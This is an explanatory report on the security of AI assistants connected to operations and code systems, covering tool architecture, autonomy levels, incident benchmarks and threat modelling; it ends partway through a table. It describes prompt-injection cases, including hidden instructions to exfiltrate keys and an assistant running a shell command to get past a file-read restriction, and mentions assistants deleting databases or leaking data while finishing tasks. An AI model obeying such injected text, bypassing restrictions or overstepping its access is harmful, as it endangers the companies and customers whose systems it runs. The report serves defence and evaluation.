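# Security of AI assistants connected to engineering and operations systems

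## What these assistants are and how they are connected

AI assistants for engineering and operations use language models to read from the tools a company uses to build and run its software, and may also act on those tools. The tools include logs, alerts, tickets, code repositories, deployment systems and cloud consoles. Companies connect assistants to them mostly to shorten outages and make routine code changes. This creates a security problem because the job requires an assistant to read text that people outside the company can write, hold credentials for production systems, and often change those systems.

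### Operations assistants and coding assistants

An operations assistant investigates failures in running services. It takes over part of site reliability engineering (SRE), which is the work of keeping software services available and healthy. It works mainly from telemetry, the data that running software records about itself. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2025), who surveyed 183 papers on language models in this field, sort telemetry into metrics (measurements such as processor use or latency), logs (records of single events, such as an error or a transaction) and traces (the path of one request through the services that handle it).

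A coding assistant works in a code repository and in the build pipeline (also called CI/CD), the automated steps that test, package and deploy code. GitHub's Copilot cloud agent is typical. A developer assigns it an issue (a written bug report or task). According to Visual Studio Code's *Explore Agentic Development*, the assistant then analyses the repository, edits files, runs builds and tests in an isolated environment, and opens a pull request, a proposal to merge its changes into the main code. Microsoft's *Summary* of the product mentions that a firewall surrounds that environment and that the pull request is a draft, which leaves approval to a human reviewer.

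The two kinds increasingly overlap. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, gives its DevOps Agent an index of the customer's code so it can suggest code-level fixes during an outage. Cognition, which makes the coding assistant Devin, launched a version for production alerts in October 2026. *Introducing Devin Oncall* (Rachleff, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer where Devin often fixes medium-severity problems itself, or opens and tests a pull request before paging an engineer. A company that connects an assistant for outages may therefore also be giving it write access to code.

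Software for this work is older than language models. The research firm Gartner introduced the term AIOps in 2016 for machine learning applied to operations data. Zhang and colleagues write that the tools of that generation needed engineers to extract useful features from raw data by hand, lost accuracy after even minor changes to the monitored software, and needed a separate model for each task. For repairs, most only routed the incident to a team or suggested a solution. Operations teams also relied on hand-written playbooks. Zhu, Cahoon and colleagues describe these in *SuperDRI* as laborious to maintain and quick to go out of date.

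Language models changed this because they can read logs, tickets and playbooks without conversion, write a query or a script, and call other programs. The first specialised products relied on essay-length prompts and specially trained models. Rachleff and colleagues, some of whom built such products, recall that models settled on an answer too early and attempted large code changes when a simple rollback would have worked. They now argue that better models have made most of this prompting and special training unnecessary, but they have a commercial interest in that claim because they are selling a replacement.

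Products in use in late 2026 include AWS DevOps Agent, Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent, Devin Oncall, and Goal Agents, which the monitoring company Honeycomb (2026) made generally available on 1 December. Large cloud companies also run their own assistants, such as Google's AI Operator and Microsoft's SuperDRI. SuperDRI learned its troubleshooting steps from more than 1,300 past database incidents and runs only read-only queries.

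### One outage, from alert to remediation

Microsoft's training lab *Optimizing Azure Reliability using Azure SRE Agent* divides the assistant's working cycle into seven steps: detect, investigate, explain, propose, approve, execute and verify. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident that can illustrate these steps. A company deploys a routine update to one of its services, and soon afterwards the service responds more slowly than its target allows.

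*AI in SRE*, a white paper by Google engineers Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes AI Alert, a Google assistant that starts automatically when an alert fires. It intercepts the alert before a person sees it and has about two minutes to query monitoring data, logs, records of recent changes and maps of service dependencies. It attaches its findings to the alert, with links to the source data, but it cannot change anything.

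In the slow-service case, the assistant looks up what changed recently and who owns the service. It then runs a few queries to narrow down the cause. These check whether the slow requests are all on the new version, and whether the delay arises in the service or in a database it calls.

The assistant uses the answers to form a diagnosis. Engineers call this root-cause analysis, which means working out what started a failure rather than identifying its symptoms. The assistants are weakest at this step. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?* (2026), Alex Palcuie, a reliability engineer at Anthropic, rates the company's own model as superhuman at reading logs and traces but still poor at telling causation from correlation. The update is a possible cause because it came just before the slowdown, but a surge in traffic in the same ten minutes would fit the timing equally well.

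The cause of a fault can also be in a different system from the one showing the symptom. When the restaurant-software company Zenchef had a customer-facing fault and its monitoring showed nothing significant, its team pasted the problem into AWS DevOps Agent. The assistant ruled out authentication, checked recent deployments, and traced the fault to a wrong permission setting on the machine that hosted GitHub. According to AWS, this took 20 to 30 minutes. An assistant that could read only the failing service's logs could hardly have found that setting, which is why operations assistants tend to receive such broad read access.

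The next step is remediation, a change made to end a failure, such as a restart, a rollback or a configuration edit. For the slow service, the assistant might propose switching off the new feature or shifting traffic elsewhere. Depending on its settings, it either stops at the recommendation or carries out the change. Bilal and colleagues recommend that any change first pass automatic policy checks, then be applied to a small share of the system, and be rolled back automatically if measurements get worse.

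Finally, the assistant checks whether the remediation worked. Google's AI Operator waits for a set period and stops if the alert clears. Otherwise, it investigates again and looks for another remedy. If it cannot find the cause, it passes the case and its investigation history to a person. AWS reports that preview customers resolved incidents up to 75% faster with its product, but this is a vendor's figure and needs scrutiny.

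### The parts of the connection

To roll back the update, the assistant's model produces text that names a function and its arguments. This text has no effect until a surrounding program, which Google's engineers call the harness, reads it and passes the request to a tool server, a program that offers an assistant a set of callable functions. The tool server then presents a credential to the target system, here the deployment system. A credential is a secret or token that proves identity and carries permissions. The target system checks the credential's scope, meaning the resources and operations it permits, and performs the rollback.

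| Part | Role | Limit it can enforce |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Produces text, including requests to call functions | None; training only makes some requests less likely |
| Surrounding program | Assembles the model's input and runs or refuses its requests | Which tool servers connect, and which requests wait for a person |
| Tool server | Turns a request into a call on the target | Which functions exist and which arguments they accept |
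| Credential | Proves identity and carries permissions | None alone; its scope tells the target what to allow |
| Target system | Holds the data and makes the change | Refusal of anything outside the scope |

Many products connect these parts through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. TechInformed reports that its adopters include ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot. The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) calls the surrounding program the "host". The host keeps the full conversation, opens a separate connection to each tool server, and is responsible for enforcing security policy and consent. A tool server should receive only the context it needs and should not see into other servers. Developers must implement these rules in their own software because, as TechInformed points out, the protocol itself cannot enforce consent, privacy or tool safety. Two products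 that both support MCP may therefore differ widely in what they prevent.

Azure SRE Agent can run any command that Azure's command-line tool can run, and its identity's permissions in Azure, the target system, are the only limit on its actions, according to Microsoft's *Execute mitigations*. The examples there range from restarting a web application to creating a role assignment, which gives an identity new permissions. An assistant allowed to create role assignments could widen its own access.

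The product also has an approval setting, which Microsoft's *Run modes* treats as separate from permissions. The setting determines whether the assistant must ask before acting on resources that its permissions allow it to reach. Loosening either one leaves the other unchanged. For example, Microsoft notes that switching the assistant's Google Cloud connection from read to write gives it no additional permissions in Google Cloud.

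Google adds a separate control service between AI Operator and production. AI Operator cannot run a script against production directly, so it sends its request to this service, which rehearses the change without making it, confirms that the change relates to an open incident, and looks for other actions under way at the same time. These are gates, which are checks outside the model that an action must pass before it runs. Papapanagiotou and colleagues stress that the underlying safety checks are the same whether a person or an assistant makes the request.

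### Instructions and data in one stream

The model's row in the table reads "none" because the model receives all its input as a single text. The surrounding program builds this text by joining the company's standing instructions, the engineer's question, the ticket, and the log lines returned by a query. The model processes it as a sequence of tokens, which are short pieces of text, and repeatedly predicts the next one. Labels in the text can indicate which parts are instructions and which are evidence, but nothing forces the model to follow them.

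Prompt injection is text placed where a model will read it, written to make the model serve an attacker's aim. David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives a harmless example. A recruiter uses a model to score whether each CV meets the requirements for a job. One candidate adds hidden text to a CV, telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate for interview. The model receives the recruiter's and the candidate's instructions in the same stream of text, and may follow the candidate's. The candidate doesn't need access to the recruiter's system. An attacker could target an operations assistant in the same way through a support ticket, a code comment or a log entry (the last case is known as telemetry injection).

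The title refers to an older attack in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers largely ended that attack with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database always treats form input as data. Language models have no equivalent. Developers can train a model to favour its operator's instructions, mark outside text as data, or scan for suspicious phrases, and David C accepts that some of these measures make attacks harder. Filters for known phrases are the least effective, since an attacker can reword a sentence endlessly. David C thinks it quite possible that no one will ever fully fix prompt injection, and advises designers to rely on safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do.

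### Confused deputies, least privilege and blast radius

A confused deputy is a program that someone induces to use its legitimate permissions on their behalf when they lack those permissions themselves. The recruiter's model was one, because it could approve an application and the candidate could not. The idea predates language models, and ordinary software can have the same flaw. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* (2025) lists it among the attacks on MCP proxy servers, which are tool servers that pass requests on to another company's service. Programmers can repair the flaw in conventional software, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable" and concludes that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor place to use one.

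Least privilege means giving an identity only the permissions its task requires, and only for as long as it needs them. At Google, each assistant has its own identity and receives access on demand. Google does not let assistants run on their developers' standing credentials, because one bad prompt with that access could bring down its serving infrastructure worldwide.

David C also describes a stricter rule, from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, that a model should have no more privileges than the party whose text it is processing. This is easy to apply to a program that sorts email but much harder in operations, where anyone who can send a request to a website may leave text in its logs. Taken literally, the rule would bar an assistant that reads those logs from accessing production systems, and most companies that want automatic remediation will accept a weaker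 rule.

Blast radius is everything that a single wrong action or stolen credential can damage. Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect it to be larger for an assistant than for a human operator, because the assistant acts faster and on more systems at once. It also varies with circumstances. They give the example of draining a cell, which means taking one group of servers out of the pool that receives traffic. This may be low-risk on a quiet night but is dangerous during a regional traffic peak.

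### Autonomy levels

An assistant's autonomy level is how much it may do without a person. At the lowest level, it only reads and summarises telemetry. At the second level, it recommends a remedy for a probable cause, and an engineer carries out the remedy by hand. At the third, it prepares the exact command or code edit, and a person only has to approve it. At the highest level, it carries out the change itself and reports afterwards.

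Azure SRE Agent offers the last two as settings. In Review mode, it might report that a production application is short of memory, propose a restart with 30 to 60 seconds of possible downtime, and show two buttons, Approve and Deny. In Autonomous mode, it restarts the application and then reports the restart. Review mode requires approval only for operations on Azure infrastructure. The agent can still send an email or post to a chat channel without approval unless the customer adds further controls.

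One assistant can work at several levels of autonomy. AI Operator acts alone on minor incidents but needs a person's approval for critical operations. Google's control service can withdraw permission to act alone case by case, sending a request to a human engineer when the risk looks high. Several formal schemes define these levels. Google's divides the top level into single actions in well-understood situations and handling a whole incident, including second attempts when the first remedy fails.

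There is less research on assistants with more autonomy. Bilal and colleagues found 13 evaluated operational systems built on language models. Eight were read-only, and the other five proposed changes or executed them within narrow bounds. None of the 13 had been tested on the complete sequence of proposal, independent checking, execution and rollback.

There is still commercial pressure to give assistants more autonomy, because waiting for approval uses up some of the time they save. *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that on 1 December 2026 AWS released a preview of Greenlight, a service that translates a customer's rules for its assistants into formal logic and uses mathematical proof to show that the assistants will follow them. The proof does not rule out harmful actions that the customer's rules allow.

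### Three sources of harm

An outsider can steer the assistant, usually through prompt injection. This is hard to detect because the access system is working correctly. The credential is genuine, its scope covers the action, and the target system does what an authorised caller asked.

Harm can also come from a flaw or a stolen credential in the service around the assistant. An attacker who steals a token from a tool server can call the target system directly, without having to persuade the model or get past the approval buttons in the surrounding program. According to TechInformed, the US National Security Agency attributes much of MCP's risk to how developers implement the protocol.

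An assistant can also do harm by mistake, with no attacker involved. Wheatley refers to dozens of cases in which assistants, while trying to finish a task, leaked customer data, took important databases offline or deleted them. In the slow-service outage, the equivalent would be rolling back an update that hadn't caused the problem, and with it a security fix that shipped in the same release.

These cases need different defences, because screening incoming text won't stop someone from using a stolen token, and replacing tokens every hour won't prevent a bad diagnosis. A narrow scope, enforced by the target system, limits the damage in all three cases but cannot prevent harmful actions within that scope. Investigators may also struggle to tell the cases apart afterwards. An unnecessary rollback looks the same in the deployment history whether a planted log line prompted it or the model misread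 a graph. Only a record of what the assistant had read beforehand could distinguish the two.

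## Deciding whether an assistant will reduce incidents

An assistant reduces a company's yearly downtime only if it shortens existing outages by more hours than it adds by causing new ones. One large study measured the time saved in real operations, and several laboratory tests measured whether assistants can find and fix faults. There is much less evidence on the outages that assistants cause.

### Meta's study of Diviner

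The large study, *Diviner* (Ghosh, Liu and colleagues, 2026), comes from Meta and describes an assistant that does root-cause analysis for the company's recommendation and ranking systems. The assistant has supported several thousand incidents and runs several thousand investigations a month in response to alerts.

When an alert triggers Diviner, a lead model retrieves an investigation plan written by the engineers who own the service, along with summaries of similar past incidents. It splits the plan into questions and gives each one to a separate worker model that has only the tools needed to answer it. The models may draw a hypothesis from a past incident but must support it with current data. The surrounding program records timed-out queries as failures, so the models can't treat them as a sign that nothing was wrong. Diviner cannot change production. Engineers decide whether and how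 to mitigate the incident (end the harm to users).

After each incident, a judging model compared Diviner's saved investigation with the cause that engineers had established. Diviner identified the exact root cause in 45% of the scored cases and gave a useful direction, such as pointing to the right subsystem, in 60%. These figures exclude incidents without a reliable record of the true cause, which may well have been among the harder ones. The exact-cause rate was 55% for infrastructure, hardware and network faults, 40% for faulty code deployments, and 25% for faults introduced by experiments on users. In a recent subset of about 100 incidents, Diviner took a median of seven minutes to produce its first useful hypothesis.

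Among teams that had written their own procedures for Diviner, the time from detection to mitigation was about 52% lower in incidents where Diviner ran (95% confidence interval 45.7 to 57.9%). This time includes investigation, coordination and recovery. Engineers also spent about 15% less effort before mitigation. Among teams that had not written procedures, the reduction was only 0 to 10%. That figure is more relevant than the 52% to a company that plans to buy a product and use it without writing procedures.

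None of this proves that Diviner caused the reduction. Nobody can observe the same incident both with and without the assistant, so Ghosh and colleagues compared different incidents. The 52% therefore includes the effects of any other differences between the two groups. Teams that make time to write procedures may have better monitoring or more experienced staff, and writing them may help engineers even when Diviner doesn't run. The assisted group may also have contained more faults that a quick rollback could fix, which could matter a lot because median mitigation times at Meta vary more than tenfold with the cause. If engineers mostly used Diviner when they were stuck, the comparison could instead understate its effect. The confidence interval accounts for chance variation but not for any of these differences.

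A rough calculation suggests that Diviner does not account for all of the 52% reduction. If all incidents lasted equally long and Diviner helped only in the 60% where it gives a useful direction, it would have to shorten those incidents by 87% to cut total time by 52%, even though people still do the coordination and recovery. The calculation is rough because the 60% covers all scored investigations, while the 52% covers only teams with their own procedures, where Diviner may perform better.

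Ghosh and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison on past incidents. The same Claude model investigated each incident with and without Diviner's procedures and surrounding software, starting from the same alert. Adding the procedures and software raised the mean exact-cause score by 11 percentage points, to 30%, with a confidence interval of 3 to 20 points. It also cut the running time by 52%, which matches the incident figure only by coincidence. This comparison does support a causal claim about diagnosis, but not about the length of outages.

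### Tests with planted faults

Researchers plant faults in a running test system to see whether an assistant can repair them, because replaying old incidents can't show this. They know the true cause of each planted fault and can check whether the system recovers.

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) contains 90 such problems on Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software in containers. The assistant has 30 minutes to submit a written diagnosis and repair the fault. A judging model scores the diagnosis with nine yes-or-no questions, and it agreed with a human expert on 95% of a 100-case sample. Software checks the repair by testing whether the fault is gone and the application is healthy.

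Clark and colleagues tested four pairings of an assistant with a model, each with and without unrelated minor disturbances in the background. The pairings diagnosed the problem in 38.1 to 72.6% of runs, mitigated it in 40.4 to 78.5%, and did both in 26.7 to 60.7%. The best pairing, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, did both in 60.7% of runs without the disturbances and 53.7% with them. All four pairings diagnosed less accurately with the disturbances because they fixed on the first plausible anomaly. Some found evidence of the real cause but discarded it because it didn't fit that anomaly.

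Unfamiliar failures were harder still. Claude Code got both parts right in 60.8% of runs without noise on problems taken from older benchmarks, compared with 28.2% on the 13 problems with new kinds of failure. In one of these 13, the cause was intermittent disk errors, but Claude Code and Stratus, a specialised operations assistant, blamed the application's code in every run and never proposed checking the disk.

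After a wrong diagnosis, assistants still mitigated the fault in 22 to 62% of cases, partly because they saw that the failure persisted and kept trying other changes. With Sonnet 4.6 and no added noise, Stratus averaged 3.8 attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a correct one. Extra attempts do no harm in a test system, but in production each one changes a service that is already failing.

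In SREGym, the assistant gets one problem at a time and is told that there is a problem. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) removes both kinds of help. It plants about sixty faults in an hour, followed by half an hour with no new ones. Each fault lasts four to twelve minutes, and on average about six are active at once. Every two minutes the assistant starts up, reads the accumulated alerts, and has 110 seconds to act.

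The benchmark gives credit for three stages of handling each fault. Let *a* be 1 if the assistant linked at least one of the fault's alerts to a matching incident report, and 0 otherwise. Let *b* be 1 if it named both the responsible service and the exact item at fault, such as a setting or piece of code. Let *c* be 1 if it repaired the fault before the benchmark removed it. Finally, let *d* be 1 if the assistant attempted any forbidden operation during the run, such as reading protected secrets. The score is then:

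Marathon-Score = 100 × (1 − *d*/2) × the average over all faults of (*a* + *ab* + *abc*)/3

Because of the products, a later stage earns credit only if the earlier ones succeeded. Tian and colleagues give an example with four faults. The assistant handles one fault completely, which earns 1. For another, it links the alerts but misidentifies the cause, which earns 1/3. It misses the other two, so the average is 1/3 and the score is 33.3. One forbidden attempt would halve the score to 16.7.

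An assistant could therefore score 33.3 by grouping alerts perfectly and repairing nothing. Keep-agent had the best score of ten methods, 41.3, mostly from grouping alerts and locating causes. It combines fixed rules for grouping alerts with a single model call each time it starts. It was also the only method to take any fault through all three stages, which it did for three faults across all its runs. No method repaired more than 2.4% of faults while they were active. A script with no language model came second with 33.5. It looks up each type of alert in a table and carries out the listed action.

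Continuous operation is harder partly because several faults can be active at once, and 39 to 76% of alerts, depending on the application, could have come from more than one of them. The assistant also spends more of its time on record-keeping as incidents accumulate. One general-purpose method went from about 4 incident reports per start to more than 35, while its lookups rose only from 9 to 14. The assistant can also run out of time. In one run, Claude Code identified the right service but tried two useless configuration changes and a patch that the benchmark rejected. It reached the correct rollback two minutes before the fault ended, too late to count.

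Some assistants also made service worse for users. Tian and colleagues compared the amount of failed or slow traffic when an assistant intervened with the amount in a run where nobody did. The change ranged from a 23% decrease to a 50% increase, depending on the method and model.

Few companies face sixty faults in an hour, and faults that end within twelve minutes leave little time for repair. When Tian and colleagues planted only five faults and left them in place, one method repaired half of them, compared with 0.6% in the full runs. They also used cheaper models rather than the strongest available. The 2.4% is therefore a poor forecast for an ordinary outage. It is more relevant to a large failure in which many things break at once, which is when a company would most want help.

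Newer models have not yet had a full public test of this kind. SREGym's results date from early 2026. Datadog and Cognition have since used the benchmark in releasing their own products, but those are vendors' tests. In May, the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) published results for ITBench-AA, a benchmark that tests only diagnosis. Claude Opus 4.7 led with 47%, and GPT-5.5 scored about 46%. The scoring is strict, and according to the description on Hugging Face, an assistant that names the true cause loses credit if it adds a symptom or an upstream mechanism. Stronger models have come out since, so all these scores probably understate what the best assistants can do now.

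Some of the difficulty is that models lack local knowledge, which a stronger model won't supply by itself. In *CloudIR-Bench*, Tran, Ha and colleagues (2026) collected 950 public incident reports from Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian. They gave eight models only the title and a summary of each incident and asked for the cause and the remedy. The proposed remedies were mostly generic, because the right action depends on details of the system that the symptoms don't reveal. The benchmark scores answers by textual similarity to what engineers wrote, and they warn that an answer can score well while naming the wrong cause. Still, the generic remedies fit Meta's experience that Diviner made little difference to teams that hadn't written down their procedures.

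The evidence supports using an assistant to investigate incidents while engineers keep control of repairs, as Meta does with Diviner. The evidence for automatic repair is much weaker, and automatic repair needs its own limits.

### Vendors' claims of faster resolution

Vendors claim much larger savings than Meta measured. AWS's figure is up to 75%. Shan and Ratchford write in *How we built an AI SRE agent that investigates like a team* that the assistant from Datadog, a monitoring company, is helping teams cut time to resolution "by up to 95%". They don't give a baseline, the number of incidents or a comparison group. Because of the words "up to", the claim would be true even if a single team had reached 95% and the rest had gained nothing. They also describe a benchmark built from real incidents at Datadog and show that newer versions of the assistant do better on it, but they publish no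 scores.

New Relic, another monitoring company, makes a more modest claim and gives more detail. Across 2025, customers who used its AI features resolved issues about 25% faster than those who didn't. In May 2025, AI users took 26.75 minutes on average and the others took 50.23, a difference of 47%. The same page has an 80% figure, which is how much more often AI users shipped code, not a reduction in resolution time. Customers chose whether to use the features, so the comparison has the same weakness as Meta's. The groups also differed in their alerts, since 46% were noisy in accounts with AI, compared with more than 70% in many of the others.

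To support a claim of 75 or 95%, a vendor would have to define when timing starts and stops. Closing an alert is a poor end point. Clark and colleagues report that in an older benchmark, 8 of 18 repair problems counted as solved if a script kept restarting the software, which cleared the alert without fixing the fault. Timing should stop when users can use the service again and it stays up.

The vendor would also have to count every eligible incident, including those where the assistant failed or misled someone, and report the typical result alongside the best. Most importantly, it would need a randomly chosen comparison group, so that the assisted incidents were not just the easier ones. None of the vendors' figures here meets that standard.

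### Whether AI-written changes add incidents

Faster repair helps little if outages also become more frequent. This matters for any company whose assistant writes code, because changes are a common cause of failure. Tian and colleagues cite a study of a large cloud service in which bugs in code and configuration accounted for 39.5% of high-severity incidents.

Clark and colleagues open their paper by stating that AI-generated code introduces 1.7 times as many defects as human-written code, and that 43% of AI-made changes escape testing and cause problems in production. They took both figures from other sources. The 43% comes from a news story about a survey, whose headline refers to changes that "need debugging in production", a broader category than changes that cause an outage. They also write that AI-generated code is already causing outages at major services, and cite a Business Insider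 story whose headline attributes one Amazon outage to AI.

Studies of actual change histories are more reassuring. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had told them to double their output with AI. By April 2026, the average active developer was opening 2.09 times as many pull requests as before the order. The share of pull requests that reverted an earlier change fell slightly.

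*Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) analysed 3.52 million changes made at Google over a year. Engineers reverted AI-written C++ code about 0.9 times as often as human-written code. AI-written code failed to build about 1.3 times as often, but a failed build normally stops a change before it reaches users. AI-heavy functions showed about 5% more growth in computing use and 8% more in memory use. Over time, this could cause outages by leaving servers short of capacity, and revert data would not show the connection.

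Reverts are an imperfect measure of incidents. Engineers can end an outage by switching off a feature or writing a further fix, and neither counts as a revert. Some faults also stay hidden for months. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu and colleagues (2026) used automated checks to find problems introduced by 302,600 AI-written changes in public repositories, and 22.7% of those problems were still in the latest version. They acknowledge that their measures miss defects, incidents and maintainability.

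The number of outages can also rise while reverts remain a steady share of changes. Users are affected by the total number of failures, and a company that makes twice as many changes at the same risk per change will have about twice as many failures. In the company that He and colleagues studied, pull requests of all kinds rose 80% and reverts per developer rose about 40%, so reverts increased even though each change looked slightly safer.

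Human review might catch the extra faults, but it is declining. At the same company, the share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. Automated review filled the gap in coverage. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar pattern across 224 organisations working on AI. People reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, by a median of 8.1 percentage points. By June 2026, reviewers were writing less than half as many comments per thousand lines as in early 2024, even on changes with no sign of AI use.

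Good evidence shows that companies make many more changes once they have AI assistants, and that people review those changes less closely. A company should therefore expect some increase in incidents unless its automated tests improve at the same time, even without good evidence that an AI-written change is more likely to cause an outage than a human-written one.

### A break-even estimate

Suppose a company has 60 two-hour outages a year, or 120 hours in total. If an assistant shortens each one by 52%, it saves about 62 hours. But if the assistant also causes two 30-hour outages, each about as long as the one an assistant caused at the software company PocketOS, those add 60 hours and nearly cancel the saving.

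The result depends heavily on the assumed reduction, as the table shows for the same company.

| Assumed cut in outage time | Basis for the figure | Hours saved a year | 30-hour outages a year that would cancel it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | "Up to" claim by Shan and Ratchford | 114 | 3.8 |
| 52% | Ghosh and colleagues, teams with their own procedures | 62 | 2.1 |
| 25% | New Relic's customers | 30 | 1.0 |
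| 10% | Ghosh and colleagues, best case without such procedures | 12 | 0.4 |

In the last row, one 30-hour outage every two and a half years would cancel the benefit. An assistant that can't change production is unlikely to cause such an outage. Nobody has published a rate of such outages for assistants with broad write access to a company's main database, so the company has to guess.

If the assistant also writes code, the estimate should include the outages that code may add. At the 39.5% share, bugs in code and configuration cause about 24 of the 60 outages. If these rose by 40%, as reverts did in the company that He and colleagues studied, there would be nine or ten more outages a year. With the 52% cut, each would last just under an hour, and together they would offset about nine of the 62 hours saved. With the 10% cut, each would last 1.8 hours, and together they would add about 17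 hours of downtime, more than the 12 saved.

The estimate counts all hours equally, although an hour in which one report loads slowly does much less harm than an hour in which nobody can log in. Outages also vary in length, and a few long ones often make up much of the year's total outage time. An assistant that is good at familiar faults could therefore halve the length of a typical outage but hardly change that total.

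The estimate also omits losses that aren't measured in hours. If an assistant deletes customer data and the backups are incomplete, the service may be running again within a day, but the missing data can't be recovered. An assistant that leaks data may cause no downtime. The estimate also leaves out the engineering effort saved, which was about 15% before mitigation at Meta. Nor does it include the product's price, the work of writing procedures, or the time engineers spend following wrong leads.

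### Running a fair trial

A company can replace the 52% with its own figure, but doing so takes some care. The simplest mistake is to compare teams that adopt the assistant with teams that don't. He and colleagues found that early adopters of AI coding tools were producing nearly two standard deviations more than their coworkers before they started using the tools. Comparing the two groups afterwards would have made this existing difference look like an effect of the tools.

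A better method is to have a script randomly assign each incident to one of two groups when an alert opens it. The assistant investigates in both groups, but engineers see its findings in only one. Random assignment keeps the groups comparable, and running the assistant in both lets the company score its diagnoses on every incident. Engineers should be able to override the assignment in a serious outage, but the incident must stay in its original group for the analysis, because otherwise the worst incidents would all move to the assisted group.

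Engineers who learn from the assistant may also get faster at incidents where it is hidden from them, which would make the benefit look smaller than it is. A company worried about this can introduce the assistant to teams in stages, in an order drawn by lot. He et al. used a similar comparison, measuring each developer against their own past and accounting for company-wide trends with colleagues whose AI use had not changed. The study's main weakness is that developers chose when to start, which drawing lots avoids.

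Before the trial starts, the company should write down what it will measure. The main outcome should be the time from detecting an incident to restoring service for users, taken from monitoring data rather than ticket closure times. The company should also record how often the assistant was wrong and how long engineers spent on its wrong leads. For assistants that write code, the company should count outages per month, because outages per change can fall while total outages rise.

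The number of outages limits what the trial can show. Outage lengths are very uneven, so it makes sense to compare their logarithms. If *s* is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of outage length and *r* is the true reduction, the number of outages needed in each group is roughly:

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *s*² / (ln(1 − *r*))²

The two constants give an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. If *s* = 1, about two-thirds of outages last between 0.4 and 2.7 times the typical length. Detecting a 52% reduction then takes about 29 outages in each group, or 58 in total, so the company with 60 outages a year could detect an effect as large as Meta's within a year. Detecting a 25% reduction would take about 380 outages in total, more than six years' worth. Including minor incidents would speed this up, but the assistant may help more or less with them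 than with major ones.

Such a trial cannot rule out rare disasters. If the assistant causes no 30-hour outage in a year, the true rate could still be up to three a year at the 95% confidence level. The break-even rate for a 52% reduction is 2.1 a year, so a year without such an outage would not show that the assistant was worth having. The company has to control this risk by limiting what the assistant can do. Running the trial with read-only access to production removes the most direct ways of causing such an outage. It also matches the conditions that produced the 52% figure, since Diviner never had permission to make a repair.

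## Mapping what the assistant reads, holds and can change

Before a company can limit an assistant, it has to find out what the assistant can do, which is often more than its settings suggest. A read-only assistant, for example, may be able to open a file containing a password that grants write access. Security engineers look for such problems by writing a threat model, which describes what could go wrong in a system, who could cause it and how. For an assistant, the threat model starts with four lists: every source it reads and who can write to it, every credential it can reach, every action it can take, and every route by which data can leave.

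For example, an online shop's assistant might read logs, customer tickets, code, staff chat and runbooks (written procedures for handling faults). It might also be able to restart a service, roll back an update, change configuration and post in chat.

### Making the four lists

The shop's engineers begin by writing down who can put text in each source, including people who do so through another system. Anyone who uses the shop's search box can leave text in its logs. Customers write the tickets. The repository contains copies of outside packages, so outside developers write part of the code. Only staff write in chat and in the runbooks. Outsiders can therefore write to three of the five sources.

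The entries for chat and runbooks are the most likely to be wrong. Bilal and colleagues treat chat transcripts and tickets as untrusted, and runbooks as only semi-trusted because they go out of date and an attacker may alter them. A larger company may have many more sources, including some written almost entirely by outsiders. Google's Detectr system, for example, spots outages from users' complaints by reading social media, support tickets and product forums, according to Papapanagiotou and colleagues.

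The next step is to list the credentials the assistant can reach, including those nobody meant to give it. Passwords and access keys are often left in settings files, old scripts and chat history. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", describes a November 2025 demonstration against Antigravity, Google's coding tool. The security firm PromptArmor hid instructions in one-pixel type on a web page, telling the assistant to collect code and cloud keys and send them to an outside address. By default, Antigravity's file-reading functions could not open the settings file that held the keys, but the model got round this by running a shell command that printed the file.

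The credential list should therefore cover everything the assistant's process can open, including anything its file-reading function would block. Suppose a search of the shop's repository turns up a database password in an old test script. An attacker who got the assistant to reveal it might be able to read every customer's address, even though nobody had given the assistant access to the database.

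For each action, the engineers list the full range of what the assistant could do. "Change configuration" could mean raising a memory limit or changing the account that receives customers' payments. If the assistant can run shell commands, the list has to include everything its credentials permit.

The list of routes out is the hardest to complete, because functions that look harmless can carry data. Willison has collected many examples:

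- Notion's assistant had a web search function that accepted full web addresses. Hidden text in a PDF told the assistant to put client data into an address and search for it, which delivered the data to the attacker's server.
- Anthropic's Claude Cowork could contact only approved domains, but these included Anthropic's own file-upload service. The injected instructions supplied the attacker's key to that service, so the files went to the attacker's account.
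- Microsoft's Copilot Cowork could email its own user without approval. The emails could contain images hosted elsewhere, and opening one sent data to whoever hosted the image.

Researchers staged all three attacks. McKerchar writes in *Inside the lethal trifecta*, an article for the security company Sophos, that the best-known cases are still mostly demonstrations. The Copilot case is the most relevant to the shop, whose assistant also sends messages to colleagues. If the chat program loads images or link previews automatically, a message that only staff can see may still carry data out of the company.

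### Counting the paths

The engineers can now connect the lists by pairing each source that outsiders can write to with each action its text could trigger. Each pair is a path to examine. The model receives all its sources as one text, so any source can influence any action. If outsiders can write to three sources and the assistant can take four actions, there are twelve paths.

Suppose the shop requires a person's approval for rollbacks and configuration changes. Restarts and messages still happen automatically, and each can be reached from three open sources, so six unattended paths remain.

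| Action | What an attacker could use it for | Approval | Unattended paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart a service | Keeping checkout offline with repeated restarts | No | 3 |
| Roll back an update | Bringing back a version with a known security hole | Yes | 0 |
| Change configuration | Redirecting payments or switching off a login check | Yes | 0 |
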